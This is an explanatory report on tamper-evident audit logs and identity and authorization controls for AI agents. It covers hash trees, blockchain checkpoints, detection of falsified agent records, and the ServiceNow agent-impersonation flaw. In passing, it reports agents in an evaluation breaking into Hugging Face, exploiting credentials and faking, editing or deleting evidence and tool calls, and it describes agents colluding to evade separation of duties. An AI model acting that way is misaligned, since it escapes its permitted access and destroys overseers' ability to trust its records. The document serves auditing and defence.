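Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arrange the hashes in a tree instead. With eight entries, where *a1* to *a8* are the hashes of the individual entries, it looks roughly like this:

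```
b1 = H(a1, a2)   b2 = H(a3, a4)   b3 = H(a5, a6)   b4 = H(a7, a8)
c1 = H(b1, b2)   c2 = H(b3, b4)
top = H(c1, c2)
```

The auditor holds the top hash as a checkpoint. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company supplies the entry and the hashes *a4*, *b1* and *c2*. The auditor hashes the entry to get *a3*, then calculates *b2*, *c1* and the top hash, without seeing the other seven entries. If the result matches the checkpoint, the entry was in the log when the company made the checkpoint, and nobody has changed it since.

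*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that proving an entry is present takes one hash for each level of the tree. A tree with eight entries has three levels, and one with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) has twenty, so twenty hashes are enough to prove that one entry among about a million is present. If the number of entries isn't a power of two, the proof may need up to twice as many hashes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a proof of about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

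The same tree can prove that Monday's log is the beginning of Tuesday's. Crosby and Wallach need this proof because they trust the log keeper even less than Schneier and Kelsey did, and assume it may cheat from the start. It could, for example, give one version of the log to the auditor and another to a supplier. If the auditor and the supplier compare checkpoints and ask for this proof, the log keeper can't supply one that covers both versions.

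Crosby and Wallach also let each branch of the tree hold a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest payment. An auditor can then ask for all logged payments over €5,000 and check that the answer leaves none out, but this check can't detect payments that nobody logged.

### What a blockchain adds to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is only as trustworthy as the party that holds it. Besides an auditor, that could be a timestamp authority, which signs a hash together with the time it received it, or the operator of a public tree-structured log. A company can also put the checkpoint on a public blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare these options and recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between organizations that haven't agreed on a neutral party:

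| | Checkpoint with an outside party | Checkpoint on a public blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals later changes to logged entries | Yes | Yes |
| What a verifier relies on | The outside party and its signing keys or records | The blockchain staying available and unaltered |
| Agreement needed in advance | Which party to use | None about a neutral party |
| Cost | Low or negligible | About $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself |
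| Reveals actions that nobody logged | No | No |

The cost estimates are for one checkpoint per 100 events and combine measurements from a test network with assumed fees. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test the other kinds of checkpoint against the blockchain, so the comparison is based on their analysis of who has to trust whom.

The company must still publish its blockchain account in advance so that a verifier knows which account belongs to it. Somebody must also keep the log entries and be willing to disclose them, because the blockchain holds only hashes.

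*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes blockchain checkpoints for agents. Brömme cautions that a checkpoint shows that a record existed in a particular form by a certain time, but not that the record was true. A compromised runtime could suppress the real event and put a harmless substitute on the blockchain. The order of checkpoints on the blockchain may also reflect network delays and fees rather than the order in which the agents acted.

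Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. For disputes with regular suppliers, the invoice company could add an outside auditor or a timestamp authority, since both sides can agree on one in their contract. A blockchain would be more useful if the company's agents dealt with businesses it had no prior relationship with.

### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

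A log of emails contains personal data, which the company may have to erase. But if it simply deletes an old entry, the chain no longer passes verification.

aiAuthZ avoids this by keeping the content of a message out of the chain's calculation. Kodathala stores the content in encrypted form next to the entry and calculates the entry's hash from a digest of the content, the decision and other descriptive fields. (A digest is itself a hash.) When the retention period ends, the gateway does the following:

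1. It clears the encrypted content but leaves the entry and the digest in place.
2. It marks the entry as redacted.
3. It adds a new entry to the chain that records the redaction.

The chain still verifies because none of the values used to calculate it have changed. An auditor can see that the gateway allowed an email at 09:06 but can no longer read the email.

Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, a term that usually means destroying the key to encrypted data. Here the gateway keeps its master key, so a database backup made before the redaction would presumably still be readable. The company would have to delete or redact those backups too.

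In the recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, event keys come from a shared batch key, so erasing one event for good means destroying or replacing the batch key. The company then needs another way to keep the rest of the batch readable. The researchers don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because that depends partly on whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person.

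Erasure can also remove evidence that a later audit needs. Keeping a supplier number in the permanent part of the entry, instead of a person's name or address, would still let an auditor check who received an email.

### Why the agent's own log can't prove compliance

The invoice agent's log may be missing an email even if it passes every check so far. Zhao uses a simple model to determine what an auditor can conclude in that case.

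In this model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party writes its own log and may omit actions but never records an action that didn't happen. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway or an authorization server that other teams run, are outside its control and accurately record whatever passes through them. The auditor can find a claim about all of the agent's actions supported, contradicted or undecidable.

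Suppose the claim is that the agent had a valid grant for every email it sent, and its log lists two emails, both with grants. Zhao considers two possible histories:

- The agent sent only those two emails, so the claim is true.
- The agent also sent an email without a grant and left it out of the log, so the claim is false.

The log is the same whether or not the agent sent the unlogged email, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures, a hash chain and even an outside checkpoint of the log don't change this, because they too would be the same in both cases.

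One authenticated exception is enough to disprove a claim of full compliance, whereas supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any violation. Suppose independent records show that the agent sent an email, and the authorization server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant for it. The claim is then false, whatever any missing records contain.

The proofs are short and follow quite directly from the assumptions. Zhao says they give only necessary conditions. An independent log doesn't prove full compliance if the agent can send email by a route that the log doesn't record.

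### One claim and five states of the evidence

Zhao applies this to a hypothetical firm whose agent needs an approved grant for every external email with an attachment. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Before looking at any records, the auditor narrows this to the checkable claim that every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March met version 3 of the firm's policy. One approval may cover a batch of emails.

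The auditor then considers five states of the evidence:

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record any emails |
| B | For one email, the agent's log, the authorization server's log and the mail gateway's log all agree | This email complied, but the March claim still depends on the others |
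| C | An email to a press address has only a click in the chat window as approval, and the server's complete log has no grant for it | This email violated the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | This email is undecidable, because a grant may have existed |
| E | The agent's signed and chained log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four | The fourth email is undecidable |

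A customer often gets State A when a vendor demonstrates an approval feature. The configuration still shows that the agent is allowed to email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer.

A gap in the server's log at the relevant time would also make the email in State C undecidable. Neither the click nor a valid grant shows what the person understood when they approved.

State E is the clearest example of a log that passes its integrity checks but may be incomplete. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same email account. The gateway recorded only the account, so the auditor can't tell who sent the email. Zhao proposes that the gateway record which program sent each message. Since nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint, the auditor also can't rule out that someone rebuilt the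 agent's chain.

The invoice company could do a similar comparison with systems it already has. Every payment request from the agent's account in the finance system should match an entry in the agent's log, and every payment entry in the log should match a request in the finance system. The first check finds missing log entries, and the second finds invented ones.

Zhao's model does not cover invented entries, but they are a realistic concern. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Brömme reports that the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, documented attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls.

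### 28 false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's software writes a false record while it runs. They modified the part of the coding agent aider that writes its record, then ran aider 28 times. In 14 runs, the modified software left a reply from the model out of the record. In the other 14, it added a sentence the model had never written, such as a report that the tests had passed.

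A hash chain over aider's own record verified in all 28 runs, which was correct because nobody had changed the record after aider wrote it.

The researchers also kept a ledger outside aider. One part logged all traffic between the agent and its model, and another logged the programs that ran and the files that changed. They then checked aider's record against the ledger for omissions (events only in the ledger) and fabrications (events only in the record). This exposed all 28 false records.

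That was an easy test, since the researchers had planted the errors themselves and knew what to look for. They went on to alter copies of records from five coding agents running on models from other vendors:

| Test | False records detected | Clean records wrongly flagged as fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Second vendor's model, five agents | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exceptions named in advance |
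| Third vendor's model, three agents, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The exceptions cover text that an agent's own software legitimately writes. The researchers wrote some of them after seeing the second vendor's records, so the later test is better evidence about false alarms. In that test, the search for omissions also correctly flagged 15 unaltered records from an agent called SWE-agent, which had left tool calls out of them.

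Reading records to find alterations is a poor substitute for using the ledger. When three language models checked copies of the records, one detected 85% of the altered copies but also flagged 42% of the clean ones. The most reliable of the three flagged 5% of the clean copies but missed about half of the alterations.

A ledger's accuracy depends on where it gets its information. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed test result into a pass before the model or the agent's record received it. The log of model traffic contained the same false result. The log of programs still showed that the test had ended with an error, and it exposed the change in all 11 cases where there was a failure to hide. For the invoice agent, a log of model traffic could contain a false payment confirmation, so the company would also need the finance system's log.

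The ledger still has gaps. The output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model, so the ledger holds only the program's exit code for that call. An action that avoids both points of observation leaves no trace. All the tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to an agent that works with email and invoices all day.

Messages between agents can help reveal gaps in the log. In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on, while the system keeps delivery receipts. If the supplier-check agent cites a request from the invoice agent that isn't in the log, an auditor knows that an entry is missing. The auditor still can't see instructions that agents exchange outside the recorded channel.

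Few agent products seem to keep such an independent record. Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. They found none with a tamper-evident log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, though three had only part of such a log. A check with another vendor's model also turned up no complete example. The sample excludes products without public source code, and a company can add its own gateway to any of these frameworks.

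A company that keeps both the agent's record and the ledger could still falsify both so that they match. To detect this, an outsider needs a copy that the company can't change, which the model provider may have. In the third vendor's runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. This check works only if the provider keeps the calls, and it covers exchanges between the agent and the model but not what the agent then did in other systems.

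## Whether agents can inherit an organization's existing trust model

Most of the independent records for checking an agent's log come from systems the company ran before it had agents, such as its finance system and mail gateway. Its roles, secrets manager and approval rules usually predate its agents too. Companies have spent years on these controls and would like their agents to inherit them. But "inherit" can mean three different things, and agreeing to one doesn't mean agreeing to the others.

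### Three meanings of "inherit"

An agent may inherit a user's permissions. If the invoice agent works under Ruiz's account, it can do whatever Ruiz can do. NIST staff describe this as common for agents on employees' own computers, where it gives the agent broad access and makes it hard to keep a central list of agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

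An agent may also inherit the company's existing controls. The finance system checks the agent's role with the same software that checks a clerk's, the agent's keys are kept in the company's usual secrets manager, and its actions are recorded in the usual log store. The agent still has its own account, which may have far fewer permissions than Ruiz's.

Finally, an agent may inherit an approval. The company's security team has already reviewed the finance system's controls and accepted them for production use. If the agent uses the same controls, the company may assume that the approval also covers the agent.

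A company can apply its existing controls to an agent without letting the agent inherit existing permissions or approvals. The invoice company could give the agent its own account and a role that only submits payment requests, and let the finance system enforce that role as it does for everyone else. The security team could then review the agent as a new case, including what happens when a supplier's email manipulates it. The three can be handled separately because permissions determine what the agent may do, controls enforce those limits, and an approval records someone's judgment that the limits are sufficient.

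### The case for established controls

Munalingal says software vendors give two answers when a customer asks what stops an agent from doing the wrong thing. Most offer a governance layer built for AI, with its own policy engine, permission concepts and audit mechanisms. The customer then has to trust both the model and a second unproven system meant to constrain it. The new layer "starts at zero" because nobody has run it in the customer's production environment or found its gaps.

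An established platform may have years of records showing who was responsible for each change it made to production systems. Munalingal treats that history as evidence no new layer can offer. Using the existing platform also shortens the security review, because the security team only has to confirm that agents are subject to controls it has already approved, rather than evaluate an entire second system. Munalingal considers this review the main obstacle to using agents in production, and therefore thinks shortening it matters more than improving the model.

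Itential's platform sets separate permissions for who may build an agent, which tools it may call and who may run it. The same engine that already limits everything else on the platform enforces these permissions. If a company connects an agent to a system only through a read-only integration, the agent can't change anything in that system, regardless of its reasoning.

Munalingal has a commercial interest in this conclusion and gives no figures for how much time companies save. Still, the argument applies beyond Itential's product. A company's staff know how their existing controls fail and how to fix them, while a new policy engine can be misconfigured for months before anyone notices.

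Itential's agents don't inherit a user's permissions, since an agent can't call a tool outside its granted set, whatever the operator types. Munalingal combines the other two meanings of "inherit", arguing that agents under the same controls can rely on much of the same approval.

### The case for extending them

NIST staff, OpenAI, AIMS and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, would keep the existing infrastructure but treat agents as a new kind of principal within it.

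CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) sets out the most complete plan. CoSAI (2026) says that agents break the assumptions behind traditional access management, because they work continuously without anyone signing in, companies create and delete them all the time, and they act partly for users and partly on their own. It considers it a mistake to treat them like service accounts. Yet it calls the task "an extension problem, not a rip-and-replace problem", since companies can build on the identity providers, policy engines, secrets managers and logs they already have. It proposes three phases:

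1. **Visibility.** The company registers every agent, eliminates shared accounts and starts a log of agents' actions that nobody can alter. It should do this as soon as it introduces agents.
2. **Contextual access.** Higher-risk agents get short-lived tokens, and access decisions take account of the agent's purpose and circumstances.
3. **Full agent management.** The company adds delegation across organizations, continuous re-evaluation of access and human approval for critical actions.

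CoSAI classifies agents by what they can do and how sensitive the resources they use are, so an agent that answers common questions needs much less control than one that makes payments.

NIST staff want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. They say agents will worsen a company's existing access problems, so the company should assess its current practices before it builds on them. OpenAI warns against treating an agent's identity as equivalent to an employee's, and points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the company has authorized.

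A good reason to extend existing controls to agents is that the principles behind them still hold. Surapani and colleagues say that none of the principles they apply to agents is new, including least privilege and checking every attempt at access. Agents change who does what, because the model that chooses an action, the user who requested the task, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate. Surapani and colleagues therefore want an authorization decision at each tool call, instead of broad trust in a credential granted at the start.

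The line between extending an existing trust model and replacing it isn't sharp. SpruceID (2026), a digital identity company, told NIST that agents lack a layer that combines identity with capabilities. But it would assign both to the environment where an agent runs, much as companies already assign storage and network access to containers. SpruceID also compares prompt injection to attempts to deceive face recognition systems, whose designers expect such attacks and combine several protections because no single one is enough.

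### The case for a new foundation

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, at the Singapore organization AIFT, argue that identity infrastructure for agents has to start from first principles. They compare people and agents in four respects:

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | A body | Model weights, instructions and credentials, all of which can change |
| Persistence | Continuous | The model persists, but its working context often resets |
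| Verification | Stable features such as fingerprints | No stable behavior to check, since the same input can lead to different actions |
| Legal standing | Rights of their own | None, so its identity derives from a person or organization |

Otsuka and colleagues conclude from this that relaxing or extending identity systems for people cannot produce identity systems for agents. Current methods authenticate the "container" of an identity, such as a token or certificate, but not its content, which includes the model's weights, its instructions and the intent behind its next tool call. An agent can therefore pass every check and act outside its mandate a moment later.

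This comparison leaves out ordinary software programs, which companies have identified for years even though they have no fingerprints or legal standing. AIMS builds on the standards for identifying those programs, SPIFFE and WIMSE, which Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate as ready for production. They report that the payments company Block already uses these standards with OAuth. Their case is stronger for delegation, because no production-ready standard lets every system in a chain of agents trace a request back to the person who started it.

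A reader commenting on NIST's post made a related objection, that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. In another comment, David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies cited his published response, *Identity Is Not Authority*, which argues that a system should refuse a consequential action unless it can establish authority for that specific action.

The objection is correct, but it also applies to people. A clerk with permission to submit payments could submit a false one. Companies tolerate that risk because a clerk can notice that something is odd, ask a colleague and face consequences for fraud. An agent may not reliably notice problems or ask about them, and it can't be held liable, so OpenAI says the organization that deploys it remains responsible. These are good reasons to add limits on individual actions, but not to discard the permissions,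 which still block any action they don't allow.

John Fiske chairs the discussion group on identity risk at the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity. He said the group had meant to extend its existing risk framework to agents but found that agents needed a separate one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. One of the risks on Kantara's list is "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while its level of trust stays the same. A separate list of risks doesn't require separate controls, however. A company could use Kantara's list to decide how to change its existing controls.

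The strongest reason for a new foundation comes from dealings between organizations. Suppose a supplier's agent asks the invoice company's finance system when the supplier will be paid. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the finance system has no prior reason to trust the identity provider behind the agent, may interpret the token's scopes differently from the sender, and can't verify that the delegation was legitimate. Google's A2A protocol, a standard for communication between agents, lets an agent publish a signed card that describes it. The signature protects the card from changes, but the agent's operator writes the description and no third party confirms it.

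A commenter from Hushmesh, a company that works on this problem, adds that an agent effectively inherits the trust boundary of whoever runs it, including that organization's staff, infrastructure and key management. Anyone who relies on the agent relies on all of these, and there are more such dependencies when several agents work together. Hushmesh wants cryptographic links between agents, people and organizations so that others can verify these dependencies.

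The invoice company can avoid much of this problem for now by treating a supplier's agent as an outsider with no permissions, as it would a supplier's email. It would need something new only if it wanted outside agents to act in its own systems.

### What a track record covers

Years of use can show that a control works as designed. They can also suggest that the company's permissions were narrow enough, but this second kind of evidence transfers to agents much less well than the first.

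Suppose the clerk role at the invoice company also allows editing suppliers' bank details. Six clerks have held the role for four years without an incident, because they phone the supplier before changing an account number. Their record is decent evidence that the finance system enforces roles correctly, but not that the role is safe for an agent, since the clerks' phone calls prevented wrong payments. A fixed workflow that performs the same three operations every night tests the role even less, because even a thousand successful runs don't test the role's other permissions.

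Agents are likely to try more of those permissions. In October 2026, three US agencies published practices for incidents involving agents. The agencies advise organizations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The advice is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it can also apply to companies that deploy them.

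The attack on Hugging Face is an extreme example. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI's agents found working credentials, shared access information with each other and exploited vulnerabilities to get into systems outside their evaluation. Those agents were in a security evaluation, so an agent that processes invoices probably wouldn't go as far. But a company that has only used its controls on clerks and workflows has little evidence either way.

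Some parts of Munalingal's own platform also lack a long track record. It logs each reasoning step, each tool call and any further sessions an agent starts, which workflows with a fixed path didn't require. This logging may be well made, but it is about as new as the agent layers Munalingal criticizes.

An existing mechanism's track record is a good reason to prefer it over a new one that does the same job, but the company's configuration of it still needs testing. OpenAI recommends placing harmful instructions inside otherwise useful content, then checking that some boundary limited the result. The invoice company could run such a test on a copy of its finance system, with the agent in its proposed role and a malicious email in the mailbox.

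### Secret storage, authentication, roles, approval and logging

A secrets manager checks which program is requesting a key, then relies on that program to use the key as its code specifies and not disclose it. Ordinary software usually does this, but an agent may not if the key enters text that its model processes. A credential broker solves this problem by having an ordinary program handle the key, so the company can keep its existing secrets manager.

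The company also has to look for keys outside the secrets manager. NIST staff warn that agents may find orphaned credentials that a fixed workflow would never have searched for, and use them to gain more access. NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse on 15 September.

A company learns less from authenticating an agent than from authenticating ordinary software or an employee. If it knows which version of a program is running, it has a fair idea of what the program will do, and when an employee signs in, it knows whom to ask about an unusual payment. An agent's credential doesn't show what the agent will do or identify a person who can answer for it. Login protocols were also designed for a different kind of user. Otsuka and colleagues note that SAML, an older standard for single sign-on, depends on a browser session, and that basic OAuth is designed for a person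 giving consent and only one step of delegation.

Agents therefore need their own identities, and tokens that name the user as well as the agent. CoSAI would also tie an agent's credentials to a signed list of its code and model versions. If someone swaps the model, the check fails and the agent can't take high-impact actions. This check would detect an unannounced change of model but, like the software checks in AIMS, would not detect a prompt injection. A company that uses a model on a provider's servers would presumably also have to rely on the provider to say which version is running.

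Roles are designed for holders who know which permissions suit the task at hand. Agents don't reliably know this, so they also need permissions limited to each task. The tools behind a role can also change. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains a write action in an update, and recommends blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it.

Roles usually control access to each system separately, which creates a harder problem when an agent combines data from several systems. CoSAI describes a support agent that draws on customer records, a knowledge base and email, and reaches sensitive conclusions that no single source contains. Booth and colleagues asked respondents how a company could determine whether a user may see such an answer. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combining data among the main unresolved gaps, so a company can't simply inherit or buy a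 finished control for this.

Payment rules often require one person to submit a request and another to approve it. The software checks this by comparing account names, which works as long as different accounts belong to different people. If the invoice agent submits a request for Ruiz and Ruiz approves it, the names differ although only one person was involved. Two agents working for Ruiz might even handle both steps. CoSAI lists this kind of collusion, in which agents together do what neither could do alone, among its main threats. To prevent it, the company has to compare the people behind the request and the approval, so the finance system needs a record of whom each agent is acting for.

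Approval also assumes that people have time to read each request, but agents can easily send more than people can read. A second model could screen requests and recommend which ones a person should see. OpenAI accepts such checks as advice but says they should never be the only protection against anything that must not happen automatically. Companies also need to watch what an agent may ask for. MCP lets an agent ask a user for more input during a task, and NIST staff note that an agent could use this to request a password. The protocol warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

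Companies that rely on conventional logs assume that the account name identifies whoever chose an action and that the program's code explains why. With an agent, the company also has to log the task, the user and the approval, and keep a record that the agent's own team doesn't write. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), who works for the security vendor Mitiga, treats an agent's own account of events as a claim rather than evidence and recommends relying on the receiving system's logs. By this reasoning, the finance system's existing log is one of the most useful things to keep, provided that the agent can't change it.

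### The ServiceNow flaw

ServiceNow sells a platform that companies use to handle support requests and other internal work. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security for such platforms, found that an outsider with only an employee's email address could impersonate that employee and run AI agents with their permissions. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

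The route went through an older chatbot called Virtual Agent, which could only follow paths that a developer had defined. Companies could connect it to outside services such as Slack. The service identified itself with a stored secret, and ServiceNow then matched the person writing to an employee's account. When ServiceNow added AI agents, it created new connections that used the same mechanism, with two serious weaknesses:

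- Every customer's installation had the same secret for these connections, so anyone who learned it could use it at any company where they were active.
- ServiceNow matched a person to an account by email address alone, with no second login factor.

Costello considers these weaknesses a fairly small risk on their own. An attacker could have sent support staff a misleading message in an employee's name, but would not have received any reply. The agents made the weaknesses much more dangerous. One sample agent that ServiceNow supplied to customers could create records in any table. Costello used it to show that an outsider could create an administrator account, log in with it, and reach nearly everything a customer kept on the platform.

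On 30 October, a week after Costello reported the flaw, ServiceNow fixed it on most of the installations it hosts. It later removed the sample agent. The public record of the flaw appeared on 12 January 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack.

The case is evidence against letting agents inherit either permissions or approvals. The agents ran with the permissions of whichever employee the attacker chose, so an attacker needed only an administrator's email address to gain an administrator's powers. A review of the chatbot connection before agents were added might reasonably have rated it low risk, but that rating would have been badly wrong once agents could be reached through it. Costello also found that the connection could be used to run an active agent even if nobody had deployed it to a channel meant for agents, so customers may have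 believed that some agents were inaccessible when they were not.

The case is weaker evidence against inheriting controls because, although the mechanism was old, the shared secret and the loose matching came with the new agent connections. They also let an attacker avoid the single sign-on and second login factor that protected ordinary users. Munalingal could fairly say that these agents hadn't inherited the company's good controls. Costello's recommendations are also mostly familiar: requiring a second factor when linking accounts, approving agents before use and removing those nobody needs.

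### The cost of a separate agent layer

A separate layer for agents can create gaps because the company must keep two sets of permissions consistent. Suppose Ruiz moves to the sales department, and the company removes Ruiz's clerk role in its identity provider. If the agent layer has its own copy of Ruiz's permissions, the invoice agent may keep submitting payments on Ruiz's behalf until someone updates that copy. An agent's account can also stay active after the company retires the agent if no one remembers to close it. Kantara lists such orphaned identities as a risk.

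Adding one new layer might not be enough, either. Otsuka and colleagues found no product that covers an agent from registration through access decisions to accountability for its behavior. The products they reviewed use incompatible credentials and delegation rules, so a company that combines several would have to connect them itself.

Strict controls can also make the agent less useful, as in Muruaga's tests, where it completed fewer tasks. OpenAI warns that employees may turn to tools with less oversight if controls make legitimate work difficult.

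Still, some checks need a component that older systems lack, such as a gateway that keeps a history of requests to several systems. A company can add one without creating a second set of rules. NIST staff point to AuthZEN, a specification that gives gateways a standard way to request access decisions from a separate policy service. The invoice company's gateway could use the service that already makes these decisions about people and programs.

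Booth and colleagues also list SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. A company that uses SCIM for employees could also use it to remove a retired agent from all its systems at once, as long as each system supports the standard. The agent would have additional checks, but the company would still have one list of accounts and one place to withdraw permissions.

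### NIST's demonstration project

A working example could show how well existing standards cover agents. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds sample systems from commercial products, proposed one in a February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The paper received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

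Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity program, said more respondents favor gradual changes to standards than radical ones. This reflects only the opinions of those who chose to respond and doesn't test either approach. Galluzzo also said that standards are normally much more mature when the center begins this kind of work.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which NIST published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for agent identity systems. Biometric Update summarizes them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have an identity distinct from those of the people and systems it works for, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The agent's own choices shouldn't determine its permissions, and the log of its actions should be out of its reach and reveal any tampering. NIST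 acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle, so even the leading public supporter of extending existing controls to agents doesn't consider them sufficient as they are.

The demonstration hasn't started. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.) The center has published a summary of the responses and opened an online resource hub, and it now accepts feedback continuously. Galluzzo's (2026) description of a 10 November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, also calls it a planned project.

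The final product will be a practice guide with example systems, details of how the center built them and lessons from the laboratory. The center has added consumer uses to its original focus on enterprises. Its February plan left out external agents from untrusted sources, such as a supplier's agent that contacts the invoice company. Existing controls help least with these agents.
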